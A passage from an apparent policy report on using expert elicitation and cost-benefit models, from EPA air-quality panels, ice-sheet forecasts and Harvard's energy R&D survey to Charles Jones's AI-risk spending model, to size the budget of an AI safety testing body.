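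An expert who predicted either no benefit (*x* = 0) or twice the average would change the average by only 9%. The test shows that no single expert dominated the panel, but not what 12 people chosen in another way would have said.

The pilot, which drew its experts from committees, provides a rough comparison with the full study. Its highest median was 0.7%, the same as the full study's lowest. EPA attributes the increase mainly to new research published between the two studies, and says that the change of experts may also have contributed. The questions had changed as well. Interviewing all five pilot experts again in 2006 would have helped to separate these causes. *Peer Review of Expert Elicitation* (Mansfield and Patil, 2006) summarises comments on a draft of the full study from six outside reviewers, including Granger Morgan.

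Jouni Tuomisto, Andrew Wilson and colleagues (2008) came closer to a real test in *Uncertainty in mortality response to airborne fine particulate matter*. They questioned six European experts, scored them on 12 seed questions, and found that they differed significantly in accuracy. Equal weights gave acceptable results, but performance weights did better and lowered the panel's median for the United States from about 1% fewer deaths per microgram to about 0.6%. The study shows that the EPA could have used seed questions, and that the choice of weights could have changed its estimated benefits by billions of dollars. The EPA's team gave its experts a calibration exercise at its workshop, but only as training.

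The agency also tried to write general advice on elicitation. A task force released a draft white paper in 2009, the agency's Science Advisory Board reviewed it in 2010, and the task force finished it in 2011. The paper describes good practice but is not official guidance, and the agency does not seem to have turned it into rules since. An office that wants to use elicitation still has to justify its choice of experts and method largely from scratch.

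### Combining 22 experts on ice sheets

Scientists know much less about how quickly the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica will shrink than about how fine particles affect health. Computer models of the ice leave out or simplify some of the processes that could make it collapse, and the satellite record covers only a few decades. Jonathan Bamber, Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues therefore questioned 22 experts at workshops in Washington and London for *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019). They used the classical model of their co-author Roger Cooke.

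The experts estimated how much Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica would each add to sea level by several dates up to 2300. If the world warms by 2°C by 2100, the median for the three combined is 26 cm by that year, with a 95th percentile of 81 cm. With 5°C of warming, the figures are 51 cm and 178 cm. Including melting glaciers and the expansion of warmer seawater brings the median rise in the hotter case to about 1.1 metres and the 95th percentile to more than 2 metres.

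The high figures depend partly on whether the ice sheets are likely to lose ice at the same time. Suppose each of the three ice sheets' contributions has a standard deviation of 20 cm. If the contributions vary independently, the standard deviation of their sum is √(20² + 20² + 20²) ≈ 35 cm. If they always rise and fall together, it is 60 cm. Bamber and colleagues asked the experts about these connections, including whether an extreme loss from one ice sheet would make an extreme loss from another more likely. The organisers of a budget panel could ask their experts how staff numbers and salaries are connected. Otherwise, the organisers will have to guess.

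The model gave no weight to experts who scored below its calibration cutoff, so a minority of the 22 experts determined the combined result. This is defensible if their skill on the seed questions carries over to projections for 2100. The weights also cannot correct a mistake that all the high-scoring experts share, for example if they all trust the same flawed ice model.

An earlier ice-sheet panel shows how much the method of combining experts' answers can matter. Bamber and Willy Aspinall used performance weights in 2013 and obtained a 95th percentile of 84 cm by 2100. In *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise*, Hylke de Vries and Roderik van de Wal (2015) combined the same answers in a way that gave outliers less influence and kept track of how far the experts agreed. Their high-end estimate was 53 cm. They argued that the experts' strong disagreement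 was an important result, which the original paper had hardly discussed. A coastal city that built for 53 cm instead of 84 cm would save money but accept more risk.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, kept the 2019 results out of its main projection. Its 2021 report gives a likely rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100 with very high emissions, counting only processes that scientists understand fairly well. It used the expert panel's estimates, together with a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse, for separate, low-confidence projections. On that basis, it warned that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out. Planners can use the main range where some flooding is tolerable and consider the higher projections for projects such as a coastal nuclear plant.

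### When to combine experts

An engineer designing a sea wall has to choose one height. To give the wall a 95% chance of being high enough, the engineer needs the 95th percentile of a single distribution, so someone has to combine the 22 experts' distributions. Following a published rule is better than leaving each engineer to pick a favourite expert.

The expected benefits of the EPA's daily limit exceeded its costs whichever expert was right, so the EPA did not need a combined estimate to justify it. Publishing each expert's estimate separately made this easy to see, and would have been just as useful if the experts had disagreed about whether the limit was worthwhile. Suppose six experts had implied benefits of $2 billion and the other six $20 billion, against the same cost of $5.4 billion. The average of $11 billion would have made the limit look clearly worthwhile, even though half the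 experts' estimates implied that it would cost more than twice what it was worth.

Reporting each expert's results separately also has a drawback. Supporters of a rule can quote the highest estimate and opponents the lowest, and a summary that gives only these two leaves out the ten in between. Publishing an average as well, with equal weights if nobody has tested the experts, would make such selective quoting harder. The organisers should take the average last, after working out what each expert's answers imply for the decision.

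A finance ministry deciding how much to hold in reserve for model testing is in much the same position as the engineer, and needs to combine the experts' cost estimates into one distribution. But when it chooses between a £30 million mandate and a £60 million one, it should first work out which mandates each expert thinks the available money would cover. If the experts agree on that, the ministry can choose without settling their other disagreements about cost.

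## Energy research: when experts were asked what governments should spend

Between July 2009 and December 2010, Laura Diaz Anadon and her colleagues at Harvard University asked about 100 energy specialists how much the US government should spend each year on research in their own fields. They also asked what the money would achieve by 2030. The EPA, by contrast, asked its experts how cleaner air would change death rates, but not how much to spend on it. The Harvard study is the closest precedent for asking experts how much an AI safety body should get.

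Earlier calculations of a research budget relied on guesses about how much research helps. *Transforming U.S. Energy Innovation* (Anadon, Bunn and colleagues, 2011) describes one that valued research by what it would save in meeting climate targets. The researchers who made that calculation had to assume how often research succeeds, and others used it to derive budgets ranging from $6.7 billion to $30.1 billion a year. Anadon and Bunn's team at Harvard instead asked people who worked on the technologies to estimate the effect of research funding.

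### How the survey worked

The survey covered nuclear power, fossil fuels (with and without carbon capture), solar panels, bioenergy, large-scale energy storage, vehicles and commercial buildings. The team looked for experts in companies, universities and national laboratories, using publications, conferences and suggestions from its advisers. Thirty people answered on nuclear power and 25 on storage, but only nine each on vehicles and buildings. The team sent four of the questionnaires by post and ran the other three online.

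Every questionnaire opened with a briefing on current costs, published forecasts and what the government already spent on research in the field. The experts rated their own knowledge, then estimated what each technology cost in 2010 and what it would cost in 2030 if federal funding did not change. For each cost they gave 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. Next they recommended a yearly federal budget for the field and divided it among technologies and stages of work, from basic research to full-scale demonstration plants. Finally, they revised their 2030 forecasts for three levels of government spending: the budget they recommended, half that amount and ten times that amount.

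This was tiring work, and only 58 people answered every question. In vehicles and in bioenergy, just four did.

Valentina Bosetti and colleagues at the Fondazione Eni Enrico Mattei (FEEM), an Italian research institute, ran similar surveys of European experts on solar power, car batteries and biofuels. They asked about fixed increases of 50% and 100% over current European spending, so everyone considered the same budgets. For nuclear power, FEEM used the same questionnaire as Harvard, and the European and American answers were similar in many respects. The two teams then held a workshop where some of the experts could change their answers.

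### What the experts asked for

The table gives the yearly budgets that the American experts recommended, in millions of dollars, and the Harvard team's own proposal.

| Field | Spent in 2009 | Lowest | Median | Average | Highest | Team's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioenergy | 214 | 300 | 640 | 680 | 1,000 | 680 |
| Storage | 23 | 50 | 120 | 240 | 2,000 | 240 |
| Nuclear | 466 | 800 | 1,200 | 1,800 | 8,000 | 1,200 |
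| Fossil fuels | 701 | 600 | 2,000 | 2,300 | 7,500 | 1,000 |
| Buildings | 144 | 200 | 700 | 680 | 1,000 | 680 |
| Vehicles | 432 | 400 | 1,000 | 2,050 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Solar panels | 143 | 200 | 300 | 410 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Total | 2,123 | 2,550 | 5,960 | 8,160 | 30,500 | 5,200 |

Nearly all the experts wanted the government to spend more than it was spending, but they disagreed widely about how much more. The highest recommendation for vehicles was 25 times the lowest. Some of this disagreement probably arose because the team asked what budget would make the technologies more commercially viable, without naming a policy goal or asking the experts to weigh their field against others.

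A few very large answers raised the averages considerably. One of the 25 storage experts recommended $2 billion, four times the next highest figure. Without that answer, the average for storage would have been about $167 million instead of $240 million.

To produce its own proposal, the team took the average answer for bioenergy, storage and buildings, the median for nuclear power and vehicles, and half the median for fossil fuels. It based these choices on an economic model that estimated what each budget would achieve. This is a sensible way to use the answers, but it makes the $5.2 billion partly the team's own judgment. Using the median for every area would have given $6 billion, and using the average would have given $8.2 billion.

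Anadon and colleagues then added about $4.8 billion for basic science and for fields they had not surveyed, based on other people's analyses. This brought their headline recommendation to $10 billion a year, 92% more than in 2009, though almost half of that figure did not come from the survey. The recommendation was still better documented than other proposals. In 2010 a business group and the President's science advisers had each called for about $16 billion a year, and three think tanks for $25 billion, without estimating what different budgets would achieve.

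### From cost forecasts to a spending curve

The team used the cost forecasts instead of the recommended totals to find out what a budget would buy. *Improving Decision Making for Public R&D Investment in Energy* (Chan and Anadon, 2016) describes a later version of the calculation for six of the seven fields.

They first chose one representative expert in each field, whose median forecast and range were close to the panel's average. They ignored how much money that person had recommended. For each of the expert's forecasts, they fitted a smooth curve through the three percentiles so that a computer could draw random costs from it. They linked the draws for related technologies, because cheap batteries for the power grid would probably come with cheap batteries for cars. Most of the experts were too tired to answer questions about such links, so the research group estimated the links itself.

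The computer then fed each set of costs into MARKAL, a model of the American energy system that the Department of Energy already used. MARKAL finds the cheapest way to meet the country's demand for energy. Its main output here was economic surplus, which is what energy is worth to consumers beyond what they pay, plus what producers earn beyond their costs.

Chan and Anadon could afford only 1,200 runs of the model, far too few to try every budget separately. They reused the same runs for every budget by changing how much each run counted:

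Expected surplus with budget B ≈ average over all runs of (p ÷ k) × S

Here S is the surplus in a run, p is the probability of that run's costs under budget B, and k is their probability across all the budgets sampled. If very cheap solar panels are three times as likely under a large solar budget as in the runs overall, then each run with very cheap panels counts three times. This weighting let the researchers estimate the surplus for 262,144 combinations of budgets, with eight levels in each of the six fields, and then look for the best way to divide any total.

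The original 2011 study provides a simpler example. Anadon and colleagues estimated how much each of three budgets would reduce the country's energy costs in 2050 under two climate policies, a strict national cap on carbon emissions and a set of rules for power companies, cars and buildings. The gains per dollar in the table are calculated from their rounded totals.

| Yearly research budget | Saving in 2050 with a carbon cap | Gain per extra dollar | Saving in 2050 with separate rules | Gain per extra dollar |
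|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.1bn (as in 2009) | – | – | – | – |
| About $5bn | $65bn | $22 | $330bn | $114 |
| About $50bn | $115bn | $1.10 | $480bn | $3.30 |

Under the carbon cap, raising the budget from $2.1 billion to $50 billion saves $115 billion, or $2.40 for each extra dollar on average. But more than half of that saving comes from the first $2.9 billion of the increase, and each dollar after that saves only $1.10. A government choosing a budget needs the second figure because it shows what the later spending achieves.

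The same research is also worth about five times as much under the separate rules as under the cap. Anadon and colleagues suggest this is because companies would meet the rules mostly with the technologies in the survey, whereas under a cap they could also cut emissions in other ways. According to the middle experts' forecasts, without new climate policy, emissions in 2050 had about a 95% chance of being higher than in 2010, even with a tenfold research budget.

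Chan and Anadon calculated the gain from an extra dollar at six budget levels, assuming no new climate policy and the best possible division of the money among the fields.

| Yearly budget | Extra surplus in 2030 from one more dollar a year |
|---|---|
| $2.5bn | $139 |
| $5bn | $26 |
| $7.5bn | $7.70 |
| $10bn | $3.90 |
| $12.5bn | $2.80 |
| $15bn | $2.10 |

At a budget of $15 billion, an extra dollar still brings more than a dollar in gains, so the paper concludes that an even larger budget could be justified. That would be more than eight times what the government spent on these fields in 2012. But the spending starts about 20 years before the gains that the table measures. A dollar a year for 20 years, with interest at 5%, comes to about $33 by 2030. A gain of $2.10 a year over the following 20 years is worth only about $26 in 2030, so the last dollar of a $15 billion budget would return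 slightly less than it cost. On these assumptions, the best budget is around $13 billion. It would be higher if the calculation included gains before 2030 or the benefits of less pollution, and lower if it included the economic cost of raising taxes.

The curve also depends on the forecasts of only six people. The 2011 study reran some of its calculations using forecasts from more optimistic experts, which gives a better idea of how much the choice of expert matters.

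Part of the curve's shape may come from the questionnaire. The team asked experts to name the budget they thought was right, then asked what ten times as much would achieve. Experts who predicted large further gains would have implied that their own recommendation was far too low. Almost all of them expected less progress per dollar from the tenfold budget. They may well have been right, since there are only so many good researchers to hire, but the team could have checked whether the questionnaire affected their answers by giving some experts a set of fixed budgets, as Bosetti's group did.

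### Whether the answers were biased

Many of the experts had an interest in larger budgets because they worked in the fields that would receive the money. Anadon and colleagues checked whether people gave more to their own specialty when they divided up their recommended budget, and found no significant evidence that they did. This is reassuring about the division within a field, but it doesn't show whether solar researchers as a group asked for too much, because nobody asked the nuclear experts what solar research should get.

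A panel can also favour a technology because of who is on it. The 11 solar experts gave the largest share of their budget, 18%, to concentrators, which use lenses or mirrors to focus sunlight on small cells. When the team showed the results to research programme managers, some pointed out that the panel had unusually many concentrator specialists. Concentrators have since almost disappeared from the market, which crystalline silicon panels dominate. The experts gave silicon only 10%. This small share may still have been reasonable, since companies were already spending heavily on silicon and public money might have achieved more elsewhere.

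The experts saw current federal spending in their briefing before they recommended a new budget. Anchoring experiments suggest that seeing this figure could have pulled their answers towards it, and the results fit that explanation. The fields' 2009 budgets differed by a factor of 30, yet the median recommendation in each field was roughly two to five times the existing budget. The fields rank in the same order by median recommendation as by 2009 spending, except that bioenergy and buildings change places.

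Congress and the experts may also have favored nuclear power and carbon capture because a demonstration plant in either field costs far more than a battery experiment. But the experts' own cost forecasts supported a different division. With a total of $5 billion, the allocation from Chan and Anadon's model was $660 million for storage and $980 million for solar panels, compared with the $100 million and $200 million that the representative experts had recommended. Fossil fuels would have received $1.25 billion instead of the recommended $2.85 billion. Hiding the current budget from a random half of the 100 experts would have shown how much of this pattern came from anchoring.

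Other researchers later compared the energy surveys with each other. Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini (2016), in *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts' confidence*, combined American and European forecasts for 2030 in five technologies. They measured an expert's uncertainty as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles, divided by the median. If an expert thinks that a test of an AI model will probably cost £600,000, with a 10th percentile of £300,000 and a 90th of £1.5 million, this measure is:

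(1.5 − 0.3) ÷ 0.6 = 2

Before peer review, the paper reported that experts interviewed in person gave ranges 33% wider than those who answered online or by post. In the example, the gap between the two percentiles would grow from £1.2 million to £1.6 million. An interviewer can ask what might make the cost much higher or lower, which probably explains some of the difference. Since experts usually give ranges that are too narrow, the wider ranges are likely an improvement. Those interviewed in person also gave more optimistic best cases. But the researchers did not assign people to formats at random, so other differences between the surveys may have contributed to both results.

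Academics' ranges were about 12% wider than company employees', and Europeans' ranges were about 12% narrower than Americans'. The published version reports differences in the same directions and that public-sector experts were also less confident than those in companies, though the effects varied by technology. These results are about cost forecasts, so they don't show whether academics or company employees recommend larger budgets.

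The early version of the paper found that more research money had no effect on experts' uncertainty, but the published version, which used a different sample, found that it increased their uncertainty. An increase is plausible because a larger budget pays for riskier projects, but a result that changes with the sample needs more evidence.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Most of the energy surveys asked about 2030, but enough time has passed to compare some forecasts with real costs. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) makes this comparison for six technologies, using costs observed in 2019. It also tests two simple statistical rules on the same technologies, using only the data available when each forecast began.

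Under Wright's law, a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, three doublings cut it almost in half, because 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51. Under Moore's law, in the form the researchers used, the cost falls by a fixed percentage each year.

Overall, the statistical rules predicted 2019 costs better than the experts did. Their ranges contained the actual costs more often, and their medians were closer. Both kinds of forecast underestimated progress in almost every technology. For 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the statistical rules did, which is worrying given the experts' record. Anadon and her co-author Elena Verdolini had helped to run the expert surveys, so they had little reason to make the experts look bad.

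Solar panels show how large the errors could be. In the Harvard survey, the experts' median forecasts for the 2030 price of panels in large power plants ranged from $0.35 to $1.25 a watt with unchanged funding, and from $0.30 to $0.85 with the funding they recommended. By 2019, 11 years before the forecast date, panels cost about $0.25 a watt on the world market, less than the lowest of these medians.

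One possible reason is that experts are reluctant to make predictions that sound extreme. The researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that colleagues might laugh at anyone who forecast an 80% fall in costs over ten years, even though solar costs had already fallen that much. Experts do learn from their errors. *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that specialists expected cheaper wind power than in a survey five years earlier, because costs had fallen so much since then.

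The statistical rules have a limited record too. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a statement from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, warns that the comparison covers related technologies over a single period, so its six results count as fewer than six separate tests. The rules also need a long series of past costs, which a new technology does not have.

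This comparison tested forecasts of cost, but the spending curve depends on how much research money lowers cost. An expert might have expected solar panels to cost $1.00 a watt with current funding and $0.80 with more. If the real price with current funding was $0.25, she was badly wrong about the price but could still have been right that extra funding would cut it by a fifth. Nobody can check whether she was right about the cut, but her error about the price still affects the case for spending, because cutting $0.25 by a fifth saves $0.05 a watt instead of $0.20.

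### What governments did with the results

The team published its report in November 2011. A few weeks later, Congress passed a 2012 energy budget with $1.8 billion for the six fields that Chan and Anadon studied, down from $2.1 billion in 2009. Congress hardly had time to consider the recommendation, so the lower figure is weak evidence that lawmakers rejected it.

In 2009 the economic stimulus law gave the seven fields in the survey an extra $7.6 billion. This was close to the $8.2 billion a year that the experts recommended on average, but it was a single payment.

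In 2015 a group of governments launched Mission Innovation, an agreement to double public spending on clean energy research within five years. By the time Chan and Anadon wrote, 22 countries and the European Union had joined. The doubling happens to be close to the 92% increase that the Harvard team had recommended for the United States. But every member pledged to double its spending, however much it already spent, whereas a spending curve would have given each country a different increase.

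The method had less influence than its supporters hoped. Nemet and colleagues note that the National Research Council had strongly recommended using expert elicitation to divide the Department of Energy's research budget. Yet Chan and Anadon found that the department still justified its requests programme by programme, with little effort to use consistent assumptions. The law required the department to estimate each programme's benefits every year, but not how uncertain they were. The estimates often came from anonymous staff in the offices that would receive the money, which made other offices and Congress trust them less.

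The Harvard team published the names of the experts it surveyed, and the Belfer Center's *Transforming U.S. Energy Innovation* page has a spreadsheet of survey results for each of the seven fields. A sceptic could therefore repeat the calculation with a different choice of experts.

### Using the method for an AI safety body

The last step of the Harvard calculation has no equivalent in AI safety. Energy research aims to make energy cheaper, and people pay for energy, so an economic model can put a dollar value on a cheaper battery. There is no such price for safer AI. An AI safety body's results are also hard to interpret, since testers who find nothing may have examined a safe AI model or missed a dangerous ability.

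Organisers could still copy the earlier steps if they chose a result that somebody can count. For example, a university could train some models to have hidden dangerous abilities and give them to the body's testers, who would not know which models it had altered. The result would be the share of hidden abilities the testers found. The table uses invented numbers to show what a panel might predict for three budgets.

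| Yearly budget | Hidden abilities found | Cost of each extra percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| £20m | 50% | – |
| £40m | 70% | £1m |
| £80m | 80% | £4m |

Ministers would see what they were choosing between, though the panel could not tell them whether an extra percentage point is worth £4 million. They could also check the predictions within months by giving the same models to teams of different sizes, a direct comparison of budgets that energy researchers never had the chance to make. The main weakness is that abilities planted on purpose may be easier to find than those that arise by accident, which would make the body seem more effective than it is.

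Finding a dangerous ability in a model reduces harm only if somebody acts on it. A company may fix the model voluntarily, or the government may have the power to delay its release. The same testing budget could be worth much more in a country with that power, just as energy research was worth far more under some climate policies than others. A panel should know which powers the government has, or plans to have, before it estimates how much harm testing would prevent.

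The accuracy results are a reason to use past data wherever it exists. Computing prices have a long record, so a budget office could extrapolate them with a simple rule and ask experts about things with hardly any record, such as how many staff hours a new kind of test will take. AI forecasters have also tended to underestimate progress, so the office should be suspicious of a panel's narrow ranges even if the median looks reasonable.

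If organisers also want experts to recommend a total budget, they should first ask every expert what the same few budgets would achieve. It would also help to ask what the body should drop if it received only half the recommended amount. Experts who want more money for everything would then have to rank the tasks, and ministers will need that ranking if they cannot afford the full budget.

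## From a risk estimate to a spending figure: Charles Jones's model

There is no market for protection from an AI catastrophe, but people do pay to lower their own chance of dying. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones used the value people place on lowering that chance to calculate how much of its income a country should spend on making human extinction from AI less likely.

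Jones began by comparing AI with Covid-19. Americans faced about a 0.3% risk of dying from the virus and gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by staying at home. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large, so a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile. Jones admits that the comparison is loose and that nobody has shown 4% was the right amount.

### What a 1% risk is worth

American agencies value each death that a safety rule prevents at about $10 million. If 100 people each face a 1% risk of dying, one of them will die on average. Preventing that death is worth $10 million, or $100,000 for each of the 100:

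1% × $10m = $100,000

This is more than American GDP per person, about $85,000 a year. If the danger is 20 years away, each person could pay $5,000 a year until then, about 6% of GDP. That is the most worth paying to remove the whole risk for certain. A programme that removes a tenth of the risk is worth a tenth as much.

The calculation counts only people who are alive now. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes, even without appealing to future generations. Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach a similar conclusion with a different model in *The Economics of p(doom)*. In some of the cases they model, people would do better not to develop the most powerful AI at all.

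### The condition for the best amount

A country should keep spending until another dollar buys only a dollar's worth of safety. Suppose it spends *X* per person and considers spending 1% more. The extra cost is 1% of *X*. If the extra money lowers the remaining risk by *e*% of itself, the benefit is *e*% of the risk multiplied by the value of a life. The cost and the benefit are equal when:

*X* = *e* × remaining risk × value of a life

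Economists call *e* an elasticity. Jones thinks it is plausibly at least 0.01, which means that 1% more spending would cut a risk of 1% to 0.9999%. This gives:

0.01 × 1% × $10m = $1,000 per person

Jones presents the result as 1.8% of GDP because $1,000 is 1.8% of the average American's annual consumption. But the $1,000 covers the whole period before the danger arrives. Spread over ten years, it is $100 per person per year, or about $34 billion a year for the United States, which is roughly 0.1% of GDP.

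The full model replaces the fixed elasticity with a curve, so that each further dollar removes less risk than the one before. It needs these inputs:

| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction with no safety spending | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of that risk that money could ever remove | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk that a whole year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0% to 99% |
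| Value of a life today | $10m | $5m to $15m |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| Discount rate | 1% a year | Fixed |

The timing affects both the length of the programme and the value of a life. A person with 40 years left will have only 30 left in ten years, so Jones lowers the value to $7.5 million. Discounting reduces it further, to about $6.8 million.

With the baseline inputs, Jones finds that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would cut the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. He also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from the ranges above. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mostly runs where the risk was low or money did little to reduce it. The average rose to 18.4% when Jones gave some weight to future generations, and to 20.7% when he allowed risks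 of up to 10%. In the abstract of a later book chapter, Jones repeats his main conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios.

### Ten years of benefits, one year of costs

The results in the March 2025 version of the paper don't fit its inputs. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person and lowers the risk by 0.33 percentage points. That reduction is worth only $33,000 per person, even at the full $10 million per life. The table makes the same comparison for each case in which Jones changed one input.

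| Change from the baseline | Jones's best share of GDP | Total cost per person | Value of the risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | $134,000 | $33,000 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | $71,000 | $11,000 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | $197,000 | $80,000 |
| Money can remove 20% of the risk | 5.9% | $50,000 | $7,000 |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8% | $177,000 | $61,000 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | $61,000 | $7,000 |
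| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | $106,000 | $43,000 |
| Life worth $5m | 8.3% | $71,000 | $11,000 |
| Life worth $15m | 20.2% | $172,000 | $57,000 |
| Risk arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | $72,000 | $22,000 |
| Risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | $173,000 | $38,000 |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% | $251,000 | $132,000 |

The cost is higher than the benefit in every row. The reason is easiest to see in Jones's test for whether any spending is worthwhile. He multiplies the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, the number of years, and the value of removing all of that risk, measured in years of income:

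0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3

He concludes that the country should spend because 3 is greater than 1. But 3 years of income is roughly the benefit of giving up all income for ten years, so he should have compared the 3 with 10.

With the full cost included, the best amount to spend in the baseline case is zero. For a danger ten years away, the correction has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, so Jones's 15.8% is the right figure for a 10% chance of extinction, and 8.3% is right for a 5% chance. Below a risk of about 2.4%, the best amount in the model is zero. A rough recalculation of the main simulations gives zero in more than four out of five runs.

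At the baseline, the first dollar of safety spending brings back about 40 cents, but that figure depends on a curve whose shape Jones had to assume. He set it by guessing how much spending a whole year's GDP, some $30 trillion, would reduce the risk. On his curve, the first billion dollars removes hardly more risk than the hundredth billion. A real programme would probably fund the best ideas first, and they might achieve far more per dollar, so the low return doesn't show that safety spending is a waste.

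### How much risk a dollar removes

Spending 1% of GDP for ten years costs $8,500 per person. Removing a 1% risk is worth $100,000 per person, so the spending is worthwhile if it removes at least 8.5% of that risk. On Jones's baseline curve it would remove about 3%, too little to justify the cost. If a year's GDP could remove 99% of the removable risk, the top of his range, the same spending would remove about 18% and be worth about twice its cost.

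There is almost no evidence for choosing between these values, and Jones lets this input range from 0% to 99%, which covers nearly every possible value. The elasticity in his paper runs from 0.01 in the rough calculation to 0.70 in the most favourable variant, a factor of 70. By comparison, the values he considers for a life differ by a factor of three, and the median AI expert and the median superforecaster in the forecasting tournament differed by a factor of eight on the chance of extinction by 2100.

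Surveys of AI experts can narrow only the probability. Even if every expert agreed that the remaining risk was 5%, the best total spending, with a life valued at $10 million, would still range from $5,000 per person (with an elasticity of 0.01) to $350,000 (with 0.70). A person who is certain that a catastrophe is coming and that nothing can prevent it should spend nothing on prevention.

### Arguments about the other inputs

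The $10 million comes from small risks to individuals, such as car accidents. To apply it to extinction, Jones has to assume that the loss of everyone is as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, tested this against what the United States pays for protection from asteroids. She estimated that about $3 billion of spending had lowered the chance of an impact that kills the American population by 0.0012 percentage points over ten years. With 340 million people, this implies:

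$3bn ÷ (0.000012 × 340m) ≈ $0.75m per life

If a life is valued at $0.75 million, a tenth of the $7.5 million in Jones's model, removing a 1% risk altogether would be worth $7,500 per person. That is less than the $8,500 per person that spending 1% of GDP for ten years would cost.

People may care about extinction even when spending to prevent it is low. Chevalier suggests that the public may find it hard to judge very small probabilities. In a 2023 survey that she cites, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. Governments may also hope that others will pay, since a country that prevents extinction protects everyone. Chevalier expects this to be a bigger problem with AI, because a country that avoids the cost of safety can also gain from faster development.

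Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, questioned the probabilities in his *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* They come partly from the AI Impacts survey, and he listed several biases that could affect people's answers, including some caused by the wording of the questions. He also asked whether a government should treat such a number as a known risk. It could instead consider a range of possible probabilities and prepare for the worst of them. That could justify spending more, but a government that is equally pessimistic about the effect of the money would spend nothing.

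Safety spending might even raise the risk. Research that makes a model easier to control can also make it more useful, which speeds up its development and sale. Lashkari pointed out that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect how fast AI develops, so the two are hard to separate. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, worried that $100 billion a year could do more harm than good, noting that people who work on AI safety already accuse each other of making things worse. If the accusations are true of some kinds of work, the elasticity for that work is negative and the right amount to spend on it is zero. The danger is probably smaller for testing models and protecting them against theft than for research that makes AI both safer and more capable.

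Joshua Gans argues in *I think we will be ok* that the only known way to reduce the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its development dramatically. He does not expect this to happen, because AI is worth too much. If he is right, most of the cost of safety would be lost output, which doesn't appear in any agency's budget.

### From the whole economy to one agency

One percent of American GDP is about $300 billion, or about 3,600 times the $84 million that the Institute for Progress wants for the American centre, but the two figures measure different things. In Jones's model, safety spending is everything the country gives up to lower the risk. That would include companies' own safety research, better security for their models, and the income they lose when they delay a release. The 4% of GDP lost to Covid-19 was likewise mostly lost activity, not government spending. Chevalier notes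 that Jones does not say who would do the spending.

*Future-proofing*, a New York Times article that the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted in 2025, suggests the money could pay for computer scientists, computing power, and lawyers and diplomats to negotiate treaties. It also puts the world's spending on existential risk from AI in the previous year at a little over $100 million. The estimate comes from databases of grants, which presumably miss most of what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

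No government AI safety body could use anything like $300 billion. At the Institute for Progress's figure of $350,000 per post, that sum would pay for about 860,000 people, and even a hundredth of it would pay for 8,600. The British institute has just over 100 technical staff. If it doubled that number every year, it would still need more than six years to reach 8,600, and it would probably run out of people to hire who can test a leading model long before then.

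NASA's asteroid programme is a more realistic comparison. It received about $300 million in 2025, three and a half times the estimate for the American centre. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of the large asteroids that pass near Earth, but at first provided little money. Serious work on deflecting asteroids began in 2015, and in 2022 a spacecraft changed the path of one. An AI safety body has no equally clear demonstration that its methods work.

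Jones's approach can still test whether an agency is worth having. At $84 million a year, the American centre would cost $840 million over ten years, or about $2.50 per American. Removing a 1% risk is worth $100,000 to each of them, so the centre would pay for itself if it removed 1/40,000 of that risk. At Chevalier's lower value of a life, it would need to remove about 1/3,000. Both seem achievable for a competent testing body. But a centre ten times as large would need to remove only 1/4,000 at the $100,000 value, which also seems achievable. The test therefore supports having a centre but cannot determine its size, because no expert could tell effects this small apart.

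Much of the centre's effect would come through companies' spending. If its tests persuaded a company with a $10 billion research budget to move 1% of it to fixing a dangerous flaw, the company would spend $100 million on safety, more than the centre's yearly budget. That money belongs in Jones's national total but not in the centre's accounts. Companies could also do less testing because the government was doing it for them. A panel that estimates the value of testing should therefore say how it expects companies to respond.

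### A third of research budgets

The best-known proposal for a share of spending is older than Jones's model. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. The paper came out a week before the first international AI Safety Summit, according to Reuters' *Governments, firms should spend more on AI safety, top researchers say* (2023), and *Science* published it in May 2024. A joint statement by Chinese and Western scientists, in Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, also asked companies for a third, and asked governments to fund outside research in at least the same proportion.

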